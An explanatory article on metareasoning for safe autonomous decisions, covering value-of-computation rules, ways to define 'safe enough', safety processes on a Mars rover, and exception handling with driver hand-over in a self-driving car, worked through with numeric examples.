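# Metareasoning for safe decisions in autonomous systems: how a machine judges whether an action is safe enough to take

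## What metareasoning is, and what "safe enough" can mean

Metareasoning is reasoning about one's own reasoning, which means deciding what to compute or check, for how long, and when to stop and act. An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its actions without a person approving each one. Metareasoning matters for its safety because the system must repeatedly decide whether to act on its current estimate, spend time and energy on a better one, or decline to act. In practice, declining means stopping, switching to a simpler and more trusted controller, or asking a person.

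A machine can't avoid this choice by working everything out beforehand. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, the economist Herbert Simon pointed out in the 1950s that solving chess by exhaustive calculation would mean evaluating more positions than there are molecules in the universe. A hospital corridor has much looser rules than chess, so working out every possibility there would be even harder. Some part of the system therefore has to decide how much reasoning is enough.

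### A robot at a door

A hospital robot carrying meal trays from the kitchen to the wards reaches a swinging door with no window. Engineers commonly model this kind of job as a Markov decision process (MDP). The model has states (where the robot is, whether anyone stands behind the door), actions (push through, wait, take the other corridor), a probability for each state that an action might lead to, and a positive or negative reward for each step, say 10 for a delivered tray and −1,000 for an injured person. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, not on how the robot got there. Solving an MDP means finding a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state, with the highest expected total reward, which is the average of the possible totals weighted by their probabilities.

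The robot cannot see through the door, so it cannot observe the state directly. It works from a belief, which is a probability distribution over the states it may be in. It might assign a probability of 0.98 to the space behind the door being empty and 0.02 to a person standing there. Hearing footsteps through its microphone would raise the probability that someone is there.

The robot reasons at the object level when it chooses between pushing, waiting and taking the other corridor. At the meta level, it monitors and directs that reasoning, for example by deciding whether it is worth listening for another second or running the person detector on the last camera frame again before it acts. Schut and Wooldridge (2002) give a chess example in *The Control of Reasoning in Resource-Bounded Agents*, where choosing an opening move is object-level reasoning and deciding whether to think about the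 opening at all is meta-level reasoning.

Listening brings in new information from outside, while re-running the detector uses data the robot already has. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) treats the result of a computation as internal information, which has value just as external information does. Conitzer and Sandholm (2003), in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, put deliberation and information gathering into a single selection problem. The arithmetic is the same for both, so "check" can mean either.

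*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the meta level its own MDP, in which the states are beliefs and the actions are computations. The transition probabilities describe how a computation may change the belief. Each computation incurs a penalty, and stopping gives a reward equal to the expected value of the best object-level policy under the current belief. At the door, the robot starts with a belief of 0.02. It listens, for a small penalty, and its belief rises or falls. At some point it stops and takes whichever action then looks best.

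### What one more computation is worth

The statistician I. J. Good observed in 1952 that the rules of rational choice take time and effort to follow, so a real decision-maker has an interest in limiting both. He called behaviour that takes this time and effort into account type II rationality, and behaviour that ignores them type I. Simon instead proposed satisficing, which means taking the first option found that meets a preset standard. Unlike satisficing, Good's approach requires an estimate of what further search would bring, and much of the technical work on metareasoning consists of ways to get that estimate.

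Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* divides the value of a computation into two parts. The object-related value is the expected value of the best action available after the computation, and the inference-related value is the loss caused by the reasoning itself, mainly through delay. The net value of computation is the increase in object-related value minus that loss.

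Horvitz's example is an automated system in an intensive-care unit, monitoring a patient whose breathing is getting worse. The treatment is dangerous, so the system needs the probability that the patient has a particular condition. The longer its algorithm runs, the narrower the bounds on that probability become. Because delay is also dangerous, Horvitz multiplies the value of the answer by a factor that falls from one towards zero as time passes. The product rises, peaks and declines, and the system should stop computing at the peak, even though more computing would give a more precise answer. If the patient's oxygen drops to a critical level, a method that makes fast early progress becomes better than one that gives better results in the long run. If blood pressure collapses, a stored default rule that needs almost no computing may be better than either. Horvitz drew the curves for this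 example by hand to show the logic, so they aren't evidence of how a real hospital system would perform.

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea the form that later researchers build on, in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). In Schut and Wooldridge's account of it, the system always holds a default action, the one that looks best on current estimates. A computation pays off by changing that default to something better. The value of computation (VOC) is then:

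VOC = expected value of the best action after the computation − expected value of the current default − cost of the computation

The system runs the computation with the highest value of computation (VOC), recalculates, and repeats until no computation has a positive VOC, then acts. A check that cannot change what the robot does therefore has no value, however much it would reveal. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies VOC to language models.

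This rule works best when the object level can stop at any moment and still return a usable answer. Anytime algorithms can do this, and their answers tend to improve with running time. Engineers measure the improvement beforehand and record it as a performance profile, which gives the expected quality at each running time. The meta level uses this profile to estimate the value of running for another second. Zilberstein (1996), in *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems*, surveyed how to control a system built from several anytime algorithms.

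Finding the best sequence of computations is itself a computation, and is often harder than the original problem. Conitzer and Sandholm derived hardness results for three settings that most real metareasoning systems would have to include. A system that optimises its meta level also needs a further level to do so, which creates a regress. Horvitz accepted that designers will often have to limit this effort based on experience or assumption.

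The usual shortcut is a myopic one, which values each computation as if the system had to act straight after it. This can go wrong when it takes two checks to change the action. Neither check has any value alone, so a myopic robot runs neither and takes its default action, even if that is to push through the door.

### Three rules for "safe enough"

Calculating the value of computation requires a scale for comparing harm with a late tray. Safety engineers start from risk, which the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 defines as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) compare this definition with the one in UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles. UL 4600 also combines probability and severity, but it counts damage to property, animals and the environment as well as injury to people. Neither definition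 specifies how much risk delivering a tray can justify.

The simplest rule counts harm as a penalty in a single score with everything else, and the system takes the option with the highest score. A chance constraint sets a fixed limit on the probability of harm. The system rules out every option above the limit and picks the most useful of the rest. A lexicographic order ranks safety strictly above the task. The system finds the lowest probability of harm among its options, keeps only the options that match it, and picks the one that does the task best. If the order allows slack, the system also keeps options within a set margin of the safest one.

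Suppose the robot estimates a 0.02 probability that someone is there and, if so, a 0.15 probability of hitting that person at full speed. The overall probability of a collision at full speed is then 0.02 × 0.15 = 0.003. Waiting also carries a small risk, because a parked robot blocks the corridor.

| Option | Task gain | Probability of harm | Gain minus 1,000 × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push through at full speed | 10 | 0.0030 | 7.0 |
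| Push through slowly | 7 | 0.0009 | 6.1 |
| Take the other corridor | 5 | 0.0003 | 4.7 |
| Wait at the door | 0 | 0.0001 | −0.1 |

Three robots with the same sensors and beliefs would act differently under the three rules. The first uses the single sum, with harm weighted at 1,000, and goes at full speed. The second uses a chance constraint of 0.001, which rules out full speed, so it chooses the slow push. The third uses a lexicographic order with a slack of 0.0005, which allows only options with a probability of harm up to 0.0006, so it takes the other corridor.

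The result of the single sum depends heavily on the weight given to harm. A weight above about 1,430 also leads to the slow push, and one above about 3,330 leads to the other corridor, so whoever sets the weight largely determines the behaviour. Koopman and Widen also object to net figures for another reason. They imagine an automated driving system that halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Many of the people affected would reject this system, even though it would be acceptable if judged by total deaths alone. They propose treating safety as meeting a set of constraints, which may include a limit on net risk. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar practice in machine learning. Engineers who have no sound way to combine several measures optimise one, such as accuracy, and hold the others, such as false alarms and running time, to set levels.

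Constraints have weaknesses of their own. Under a limit of 0.001, the robot gains nothing by reducing risk further, and the limit applies to only one door at a time. A robot that takes the slow push at a thousand such doors, with independent risks, has about a 59 percent chance of hurting somebody. The limit can also rule out every option, as it would if visitors crowded the ward and added 0.003 to the risk in every row of the table. The designer must have supplied a fallback for the robot to use then. The lexicographic rule would still send the robot down the other corridor, now at a risk of 0.0033, without any sign that every option had become dangerous. With zero slack, that rule always picks waiting, so the robot never delivers the trays.

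### Act, check or refuse

So far the probabilities have been fixed, but the robot can often improve its estimates by checking before it acts. Suppose it now pulls a loaded cart that cannot brake in time, so pushing through injures anyone behind the door. Somebody is there with probability p. Going through adds 10 to the robot's score, an injury subtracts 1,000, and refusing leaves the score at 0. A perfect check, which always detects a person who is there and never reports one who is not, subtracts 1.

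Acting at once is worth 10 − 1,000p. Checking first is worth 10(1 − p) − 1, because the robot gains 10 if the way is clear, which has probability 1 − p, gains nothing if it has to refuse, and loses 1 for checking in either case. The two options are equal when 990p = 1, or p is about 0.001. Refusing is worth zero, and checking falls to that value at p = 0.9. Under the one-sum rule, the robot should go straight through when p is below about 0.001, check when p is between there and 0.9, and refuse when p is above 0.9.

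Without the check, the robot would act when p is at most 0.01 and refuse when it is higher. The check is most valuable at that threshold, where it adds 8.9 units, because acting and refusing would otherwise tie at zero. Its value falls as p moves away from 0.01 in either direction. At p = 0.0005, the robot would lose about half a unit by checking, since the check would almost always confirm its decision to act.

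Some readers will dislike the lower threshold because, just below it, the robot accepts roughly one injury per thousand passages rather than give up a tenth of a delivery's value for a perfect check. The arithmetic is correct if an injury is assigned a loss of 1,000, so their objection is to that number or to weighing injuries and deliveries in a single sum. A chance constraint of 0.0001 would require the robot to check at p = 0.0005 as well.

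Real checks miss some hazards. If this one misses one in ten, still with no false alarms, there is also a probability of 0.1p that the robot gets an all-clear, goes through and injures someone, for a net −990. Checking first is then worth 10(1 − p) − 99p − 1, or 9 − 109p. At p = 0.02 that is 6.82, compared with 8.8 for the perfect check. Checking is still far better than acting at once, which is worth −10, or refusing, which is worth 0.

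The miss rate changes the upper threshold much more than the lower one. Checking beats refusing up to p = 0.9 with the perfect check, but only up to about 0.083 with the flawed one. At p = 0.1, checking has an expected value of 8 with the perfect check and −1.9 with the flawed one, so a robot with the flawed check should refuse without checking. The lower threshold only rises from 0.0010 to 0.0011. Misses matter more when danger is likely because an all-clear is then more often wrong.

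Starting from p = 0.02, an all-clear from the flawed check lowers the probability of a hazard to about 0.002. This is still above the 0.0011 at which the robot should act, so a second check may help. If the second check misses hazards independently of the first, another all-clear lowers the probability to about 0.0002, the robot goes through, and the whole plan is worth 7.62 instead of 6.82. But if both checks use the same camera, and the camera cannot pick out a person in white against a white wall, the second check misses whatever the first one missed. It then adds no safety, and the plan's value falls to 5.84. A robot that wrongly assumes the checks are independent will estimate the risk at about a tenth of its true value.

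The penalty of zero for refusing is also questionable. Koopman and Widen describe driverless taxis in San Francisco that stopped in the road when they met a situation they could not handle, obstructing emergency crews. The fire department reported 74 incidents of interference by such vehicles. If refusing carries a penalty of 5 for the hospital robot, perhaps because the cart blocks a fire door, the flawed check stays worthwhile up to p of about 0.12 instead of 0.083. Taking time to check can also be dangerous if the situation changes in the meantime, and a fixed penalty of 1 for checking ignores that.

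### Why the probability is itself uncertain

Applying any of these thresholds requires knowing p, but the robot has only an estimate of it. Part of the uncertainty comes from chance. A nurse twenty metres from the door may reach it in a few seconds or turn off into a side room, and no check made now can settle which. The robot can slow down or leave a margin, but more computing will not remove this part of the risk.

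Ignorance of the present state is different because there is a fact to find out, such as whether somebody is behind the door. Koopman and Widen list the ordinary reasons why a machine may not know. Some radar pulses produce no return, every sensor has a limited range, objects hide one another, and noise gets into the system's picture of its surroundings. Checks are worth making here, up to a point. Horvitz's intensive-care system kept a range for its probability estimate and narrowed it with further computation. If the hospital robot has narrowed p to between 0.002 and 0.08, it can stop refining the estimate and run the flawed check, since every value in that range leads to the same choice.

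Errors in the model are harder to deal with. Schut and Wooldridge distinguish decisions in which the probabilities are known from those in which only the possible outcomes are known. A wrong model may provide neither, because it can omit the outcome that matters. More computation with such a model makes the answer more precise but still wrong. Koopman and Widen give the example of a vision system trained on too few people in yellow clothing, which might fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. They add that road hazards may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, with very many kinds that are each very rare, so that some have not been encountered when the vehicle goes into service.

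Even modest doubt about the model can change the decision. Suppose the model's estimate of p is 0.0005, low enough for the robot to act at once, but there is a one-in-twenty chance that the model is wrong and the true figure is 0.05. The average is then about 0.003, and the robot should check first, using a method that does not rely on the suspect model. The one-in-twenty figure must come from outside the model, such as from records of past failures or a second system built on different data. Testing is a slow way to estimate it because rare hazards seldom occur in tests. Horvitz noted in 1987 that analysts had techniques for pruning a model, but no formal technique for verifying that one is complete.

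## A planetary rover with a separate process for each safety concern

An incomplete model is especially risky on Mars. Radio signals take about 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so a driver on Earth cannot brake in time, and nobody can tow a rover out of the sand. According to Universe Today's *When Should Robots Take Risks Exploring Other Worlds?*, NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft sand on May 1, 2009, after five years on the planet, and stayed there for the rest of its mission.

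People did much of the metareasoning for Spirit and its twin, Opportunity. Each Martian day, drivers on Earth chose among the rovers' several drive modes. In the fastest mode, which suited flat ground, the rover followed a single commanded path without using its cameras to adapt to the terrain. On slopes of 15 to 30 degrees, the drivers turned on extra checks, such as software that used images to assess the terrain or measure how far the rover had moved. These checks often took two or three minutes for each pair of images. Like the hospital robot, the drivers had to choose between acting and checking, but they had to choose in advance.

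The rovers also had fixed limits. *The Mars Exploration Rover Surface Mobility Flight Software* (Biesiadecki and Maimone, 2006) describes multiple layers of safety checks on the vehicle's motion, including limits on each command, such as a timeout. Mars Daily describes a similar limit for a rover's arm. If the rover's tilt changes by more than a preset amount while the arm is working, the software sets an error flag and halts further motion, and the operations team can inspect the data the next day to find the cause. A limit like this takes little compute and is easy to test, but it can only let the rover continue or stop it, and it doesn't account for how much a stop disrupts the mission.

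### The task process and the safety processes

Svegliato, Basich and colleagues (2022) observe that experts can carefully specify a system's high-level decision-making model and still have no feasible way to guarantee safety in every scenario. In *Metareasoning for Safe Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, they propose a more graded arrangement that leaves safety concerns to separate components. A task process completes the assigned task while safety processes run in parallel, each addressing one specified safety concern. A conflict resolver arbitrates between the processes.

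The system minimises both severity, which is how bad a safety concern is or would become if the rover acted in a given way, and interference, which is how much the safety measures disturb the task. The rover would hardly ever drive if the system minimised severity alone, because a parked rover is unlikely to tip over. Minimising interference alone would lead the rover to ignore its safety processes.

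The paper's abstract, in the publications list of the Resource-Bounded Reasoning Lab at UMass Amherst, covers a formal definition of a safety metareasoning system, a recommendation algorithm for the safety processes, an arbitration algorithm for the conflict resolver, and an application to planetary rover exploration. It reports that the approach is effective in simulation, but gives no figures and mentions no trial on a physical rover.

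The task process works at the object level. The safety processes and the resolver belong to the meta level, because they monitor the task process and change what it does. This is a broader use of "metareasoning" than the one behind the value of computation, because the safety processes run throughout the task and the system has to decide how much their findings should alter it.

Running every check all the time avoids the myopic mistake of skipping two checks because neither is worth anything alone. But the processes compete for the onboard computer, and they may need cameras that the science instruments also use. They must also finish before the hazard does damage. A rover sinking into a dust pit cannot compute for an hour before it decides to back out. A working system would therefore still need a way to decide how much computing each safety process gets.

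The laboratory had studied that kind of allocation on a rover before. In a 2001 paper, Cardon, Mouaddib and colleagues gave each rover activity a graph of possible methods that differed in resource use and quality of results. The controller chose its schedule by solving a Markov decision process. A similar controller might be able to divide computing time between safety processes, though a process given too little time might miss its hazard.

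Earlier work also used separate safety components for separate dangers. Tunstel's *Approximate Reasoning for Safety and Survivability of Planetary Rovers* describes a rover safety module with one behaviour to manage attitude (pitch and roll) and another to manage traction. Both used fuzzy logic, which works with graded categories such as "fairly steep" instead of a single cut-off. The module combined readings of the vehicle's own condition with a neural network's assessment of the terrain from camera images. Svegliato and colleagues' framework is more general. It handles whatever concerns the designers specify, represents interference as a quantity to keep low, and uses a separate component to handle disagreements.

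### When two processes disagree

The following example uses invented numbers and simple rules to show the problem. It does not use the algorithms of Svegliato and colleagues.

A solar-powered rover has to cross 36 metres of sloping ground late in the afternoon to reach the level spot where it will spend the night. It can drive at 5, 2 or 1 centimetres per second, so the crossing takes 12, 30 or 60 minutes. The task process plans on the fastest speed, and interference is the delay beyond those 12 minutes. A tilt process monitors the risk of tipping over, which grows with speed because the wheels hit stones harder. A power process monitors the battery, which drains more the longer the drive lasts. Each process rates the severity of its concern at each speed from 0 (no concern) to 4 (loss of the rover).

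| Speed | Tilt severity | Power severity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm/s | 3 | 0 | none |
| 2 cm/s | 2 | 1 | 18 minutes |
| 1 cm/s | 1 | 3 | 48 minutes |

The tilt process recommends 1 cm/s and the power process recommends 5 cm/s. The resolver can't default to the lower speed, because slow driving endangers the battery.

The middle speed looks like a sensible compromise, but neither process rates it highest, so a resolver that received only each process's top-rated speed would have no basis for choosing it. Each process therefore has to send a rating for every speed, which takes more computing because it must also predict the outcomes of speeds it would never recommend.

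Even with the full table, the choice of speed depends on the resolver's rule. One rule is to minimize the worst severity and use interference only to break ties. The worst severity is 3 at 5 cm/s, 2 at 2 cm/s and 3 at 1 cm/s, so the rover drives at 2 cm/s. If the resolver instead minimizes the sum of the severities, the totals are 3, 3 and 4 in the same order. The two faster speeds tie, and the rover drives at 5 cm/s because that causes no delay. A resolver that ranked tilt strictly above power would choose 1 cm/s, despite its power severity of 3.

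Using the worst rating seems the most defensible of these rules when any single concern could end the mission. Adding severities treats a 2 and a 1 as equal to a single 3, and nothing about a scale from 0 to 4 justifies that. But the worst-rating rule ignores every concern except the most serious one. If the power severity at 2 cm/s rose from 1 to 2, the worst rating would stay the same and the rule would still choose that speed.

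Interference raises a similar difficulty. Under the worst-rating rule, the rover accepts an 18-minute delay to lower the worst severity by one level. It would also accept an 18-hour delay for that improvement if the power ratings stayed the same. A designer could add slack, as in the lexicographic order described earlier, and treat severities within one level of the best as equally good. All three speeds would then qualify, and the rover would drive at 5 cm/s, as the task process had planned. Because the scale has only five levels, even one level of slack would leave the safety processes with no effect on this decision.

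The ratings also don't show how likely the harm is. A tilt severity of 3 could mean a small chance of rolling over or a near certainty of a bent wheel strut. Engineers would have to define each level for every process so that a 3 for tilt and a 3 for power are about equally bad, which involves a value judgement. As Koopman and Widen explain, ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, where "unreasonable" means unacceptable in a given context according to society's moral concepts. A Mars rover endangers no bystanders, so the judgement falls mostly to the agency that runs the mission.

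### Weighing risk inside the plan

A rover can also handle danger without separate safety processes by accounting for risk when it plans its route. Alberto Candela and David Wettergreen at Carnegie Mellon University developed a planner that does this. Space Daily's *Balancing risk and reward in planetary exploration* (2022) describes it as a way to balance the risks of a rover's journey against its scientific value. With this planner, a rover can accept a more dangerous slope to reach a valuable rock outcrop. Candela and Wettergreen model risk using the terrain's shape and material, and they tested the approach in simulation on real data from Mars.

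The Resilient Spacecraft Executive, a control architecture that its developers demonstrated on a simulated Mars rover, also accounts for risk when planning. Its deliberative layer searches for a plan that meets mission control's goals within specified priorities and constraints, so people decide the plan's limits in advance. Candela and Wettergreen's approach instead makes the trade-off between risk and science part of the planning problem.

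Metareasoning can fit into this approach too. In *Risk-aware Meta-level Decision Making for Exploration Under Uncertainty* (Ott, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a robot chooses at the meta level between exploring the ground nearby and heading for more distant areas, with risk as one input to the choice. Its meta level does not have a separate process for each danger.

The main advantage of including risk in planning is that the planner can assess a whole route in advance. Suppose the direct route to a target crosses 20 stretches of slope, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of stranding the rover, for a total risk of about 2 percent, while a detour has a total risk of 0.5 percent. The planner can compare the totals and take the detour. A safety process that rates only the stretch ahead may find each of the 20 acceptable, and by the time it rejects one, the rover is already on the slope.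 The process could look further ahead, but it would then have to predict the route and would start to duplicate the planner.

The drawback is that the planner's model grows quickly. A task model might have 10,000 states, which describe where the rover is and what it has done so far. If the designer adds tilt, battery charge and motor temperature, divided into 5, 10 and 5 levels respectively, the model needs a separate state for every combination, which makes 10,000 × 5 × 10 × 5 = 2.5 million states. This growth is one reason designers leave things out of the model. In *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery*, Svegliato, Wray and colleagues trace unanticipated scenarios to the simplifying assumptions that keep decision models tractable.

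Separate processes avoid the multiplication. Even if each of the three safety processes tracked the whole task state, their models would have 50,000, 100,000 and 50,000 states. Adding the task model brings the total to 210,000, about a twelfth of the combined model. The total is smaller because the separate models ignore how the concerns affect one another. For example, a cold motor may draw more current and drain the battery faster. The combined model can represent this, but separate temperature and power processes cannot unless they share information.

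The better way to divide hazards between a rover's planner and its separate safety processes is probably by when each hazard becomes known. Images from orbit show steep slopes before the drive begins, so the planner can route around them. Unexpectedly fast battery drain appears only during the drive, and a separate process can respond to it without replanning the whole mission. The two designs can be combined by using a risk-aware planner as the rover's task process. The designer would then have to make sure that the two parts do not count the same danger twice. Otherwise, if the planner has already accepted a slope to reach an outcrop, the tilt process could work against that choice all the way across.

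### Hazards that nobody specified

The most serious objection to the design is that each safety process addresses a concern somebody specified, so no process monitors a danger that no engineer has thought of. This objection follows from Svegliato and colleagues' own starting point, the fact that nobody can guarantee safety in every scenario. In the table above, a missing concern would be a missing column, and the resolver would still choose a speed as it did before.

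When engineers discover a new danger, however, they can add another safety process without changing the task model. With a single combined model, they would have to add a new variable, work out how it affects every action, and solve the whole problem again. Avoiding this work is an advantage on Mars, where engineers can make repairs only through software.

But adding a process can still change how the rover handles the old concerns. Suppose engineers learn that running in the evening cold harms the rover's drive motors. They add a temperature process, which rates the three speeds 0, 3 and 4 in severity, from fastest to slowest, because a slower drive ends later, when it is colder. Under the worst-rating rule, the worst severities are now 3, 3 and 4. The two faster speeds tie, and the resolver picks the one with less delay, so the rover crosses at 5 cm/s instead of 2 cm/s. The new safety process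 has therefore raised the tilt severity from 2 to 3. The engineers did not change the task model or the tilt process, but they would need to test the whole system again.

Accidents often come from unanticipated interactions between components that each work as specified. A traction process might give loose sand a low danger rating because wheel slip on level ground only delays the rover. A tilt process might give a moderate slope a low rating because it assumes that the wheels grip. On a sandy slope, the rover could slide sideways into a rock and tip over, even though both ratings were low. A combined model could represent the slide, but only if its designers had thought of it. Using separate processes makes it easier to add a hazard once somebody has noticed it, but also increases the risk of missing one that combines two familiar hazards.

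The reply also assumes that the rover survives long enough for engineers to learn from the hazard. The history in Universe Today gives this mixed support. The Curiosity rover's wheels showed the first signs of a break in March 2017, after years of driving over rough ground. Such slow damage leaves time to write a new process, although that process would have to add up the wear, since no single metre of driving is severe. Spirit got stuck in sand, which left no such time. Engineers already knew that soft sand could trap a rover, so another process would have helped only if it could recognise the sand before the wheels were in it. No choice of driving speed would have protected Opportunity from the planet-wide dust storm of 2018, during which it went into hibernation. NASA declared its mission over in February 2019.

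A designer might therefore want a process that watches for anything unfamiliar. Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, says that traditional safety engineering defines in advance the conditions a system is meant to operate in. In an open world, he says, the system should instead detect anomalies, near misses and departures from those conditions, and have strategies for adapting to them. He treats safety as continual redesign.

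An anomaly process would be hard to fit into the rover's table, because it cannot rate the severity of an unknown danger at each speed. The rover could respond to an anomaly by stopping and waiting for instructions from Earth, which is often safe. But for the rover on the slope, stopping overnight might be the worst choice available, because it has a battery to protect. The anomaly process would need a fallback that the other safety processes also rate as acceptable.

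False alarms are a further problem. Suppose one stretch of ground in a thousand holds a danger that nobody specified, and the anomaly process raises an alarm on 60 percent of those stretches and on 2 percent of harmless ones. Then 0.06 percent of all stretches produce a real alarm and about 2 percent a false one, or roughly 33 false alarms for each real one. A rover that covers 50 stretches a day would stop at least once on about two days in three. The anomaly process would also miss 40 percent of the unspecified dangers.

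Those stops could still be useful. According to Mars Daily, when a fault limit halts a rover's arm, the operations team learns about the terrain and can better predict its behaviour. Stops triggered by an anomaly process could likewise show engineers which safety process to write next. Whether that justifies losing most of the driving days depends on the mission. A team might reasonably use the anomaly process only to keep records, without letting it stop the rover.

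### Related work in 2025 and 2026

Svegliato's more recent papers concern other kinds of system. The bibliography page *Justin Svegliato* lists 2025 work on assistance games, in which a machine helps a person whose goals it has to infer, and on estimating the confidence of software agents that use tools. Other researchers have continued to work on metareasoning for agents that move through uncertain surroundings. *Think Fast! Learning to Control Online Reasoning in Stochastic Environments* (Budd, Lacerda and Hawes, 2026) describes a robot that learns to pause and plan in safer areas.

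*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) is the closest recent work on space robots. It uses a foundation model, a large AI model trained on broad data, as the planner for a lunar rover. Because the model may propose faulty plans and the rover's records may be wrong, an acting rule decides what the rover does. The paper compares three such rules and counts hazardous actions, which is a direct measure of safety.

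The comparison rule FF-Replan, which lacks a sufficient check, executed the proposed action at all 21 of its decision points in runs of the complete system, and 8 of those actions were hazardous. Six were handovers onto a stand that was already occupied, and two were removals at an equipment bay that still had power. The paper's own rule, AKR, goes ahead optimistically when an action is reversible. It executed no hazardous action in 5,000 trials with observation error rates from 0.001 to 0.02. The highest of these rates is nearly three times the 0.0072 measured on the rover.

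One of AKR's theorems predicts that the rover does no more than the minimum sensing at each decision point, and the paper attributes none of the rule's safety to its optimistic branch. If that holds up, a rover could skip checks before reversible actions without becoming less safe.

With 1,000 trials at each error rate, a result of no hazardous actions is still statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3 percent at that setting. The theorems also rest on assumptions, and the researchers measured how far the real rover departs from them. The trials could count only hazards that somebody had defined beforehand, such as an occupied stand or a powered bay. This is true of any simulation whose designers write both the dangers and the processes that monitor for them. A harder test for the design of Svegliato and colleagues would have one team write the safety processes and another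 team independently choose the hazards.

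## A self-driving car that suspects its own model has failed

The rover's safety processes run the whole time it drives. A self-driving car can instead continually estimate whether its driving model still fits the road, and switch to other programs when it probably doesn't. *Belief Space Metareasoning for Exception Recovery* (Svegliato et al., 2019), a Nissan-funded paper from UMass Amherst and the Alliance Innovation Lab, describes this design. The car's route planner assumes the road is clear. When something blocks the way, the car suspends the planner and runs a small program written for that kind of obstacle.

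### The planner and its exception handlers

The paper calls the planner the "regular process", and an exception is any situation that breaks the planner's assumptions. Each automated exception handler has its own decision model for one exception. If no automated handler fits, another handler passes control to the person in the driving seat.

The car has to infer which exception it faces, if any. The top level of the system is therefore a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose states the system cannot see directly. It receives observations, whose probabilities depend on the state, and chooses actions from its belief. Svegliato and colleagues extend three parts of an ordinary POMDP to cover exceptions:

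| Part | Ordinary content | Added for exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| States | Time spent waiting (none, short, medium, long) | No obstacle, or a static, dynamic or erratic one |
| Actions | Wait, edge forward | Run the planner, one of three obstacle handlers, or the handler that asks the driver |
| Observations | Standard sensor observations | Indicators that a process returns: success, failure, whether an obstacle is blocking, whether it is moving |

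The top level has only 4 × 4 = 16 states, because it ignores the internal workings of the planner and handlers. Four profiles summarise each process, giving the likely waiting state and the likely exception after it runs, its expected cost, and the indicator it is likely to return. Like the performance profile of an anytime algorithm, they let the meta level compare processes without running them. A single combined model would multiply together the state counts of its parts, as it would for the rover. With 30 intersections and three obstacle models of 40 states each, it would have 1.92 million states, too many for the POMDP solvers of the time.

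After each action, the car updates its belief:

new belief in s′ = η × O(a, s′, ω) × Σ T(s, a, s′) × b(s)

b(s) is the old probability of state s, and T is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Summing their product over all the old states gives the probability of s′ before the car makes its observation. O is the probability of the observation ω if s′ is the true state, so states that make the observation likely gain probability. The constant η rescales the results to add up to one.

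A policy assigns an action to every belief, which divides the beliefs into regions. The policy usually runs the planner in a large region where normal operation is likely, and runs each handler in a smaller one. The planner runs for a fixed time and then returns an indicator, which updates the belief. If the new belief falls in a handler's region, that handler runs until it terminates. It then returns its own indicator, for instance that the obstacle no longer blocks the road, which updates the belief again, and the planner can resume. When the belief is spread over several exceptions, the car can wait, edge forward for a better view, or hand over to the driver.

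The three obstacle handlers share one small model. It records the car's position relative to the obstacle, whether the left and right lanes are open, and whether the obstacle is still blocking. The car can stop, edge, go, pass, or pass with caution. The handlers differ only in the probability assigned to the obstacle clearing. The static handler passes a parked car at once because the parked car probably won't move. The dynamic handler passes a stop-and-go garbage truck with caution because the truck might move. The erratic handler waits for an animal in the road because the animal will probably move.

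### A worked example: a stopped vehicle ahead

The numbers in this example are invented. A self-driving car comes up behind a stopped vehicle that is either waiting to move off or broken down. The car assigns a probability of 0.2 to a breakdown. To pass, it must cross into the oncoming lane, which carries a loss of 10 units in time and effort. A collision carries a loss of 10,000. If the vehicle is waiting, it may pull away while the car is alongside, and the probability of a collision is 0.009. If it has broken down, the probability is 0.0002. The expected loss from passing is therefore 100 if the vehicle is waiting and 12 if it has broken down.

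| Action | Cost if the vehicle is waiting | Cost if it has broken down |
|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 5 | 60 |
| Pass | 100 | 12 |

When the probability that the vehicle ahead has broken down is 0.2, staying behind it has an expected loss of 16 and passing it has an expected loss of 82.4, so the car stays. Its camera then detects flashing hazard lights. Suppose 60 percent of broken-down vehicles show them and 5 percent of waiting vehicles do. Assuming the vehicle's condition has not changed, the car multiplies each probability by the matching percentage, which gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for a breakdown and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for waiting. The probability of a breakdown is now 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.04) = 0.75. The expected loss is now 46.25 for staying and 34 for passing, so the car should pass. The two expected losses are equal when the probability of a breakdown is about 0.66.

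A chance constraint would lead to a different decision. When the probability of a breakdown is 0.75, the probability of a collision while passing is still 0.0024. If the limit is 0.001, the car has to stay behind the vehicle until the probability of a breakdown reaches about 0.91. One more observation would raise it that far if the observation were at least 3.3 times as likely with a broken-down vehicle as with a waiting one. Seeing the vehicle stay still after the traffic in front of it has moved off might be enough.

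### The simulated route and the prototype

Svegliato and colleagues tested the design on a simulated route with 12 obstacles: three static, three dynamic, three erratic and three that the car could not recognise. They compared a car with no handlers to four versions with progressively more handlers. An incident is an exception that keeps the car from finishing the route because it collides or waits endlessly.

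| Handlers available | Incidents | Time driven autonomously | Hand-overs to the driver | Route time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | – | – | – |
| Driver only | 0 | 51.4% | 12 | 750.2 s |
| Driver, static | 0 | 60.3% | 9 | 700.0 s |
| Driver, static, dynamic | 0 | 72.0% | 6 | 649.8 s |
| Driver and all three | 0 | 84.3% | 3 | 599.5 s |

The whole improvement in safety comes from the driver. Incidents drop from 12 to 0 as soon as the car can hand over control, even without automated handlers, and the model assumes that the driver can deal with every obstacle. The automated handlers make the car less reliant on the driver and save time. Each one saves about 50 seconds over its three obstacles, or nearly 17 seconds per obstacle. Transferring control takes 8 seconds, so if that applies in each direction, almost all the time saved comes from avoiding hand-overs.

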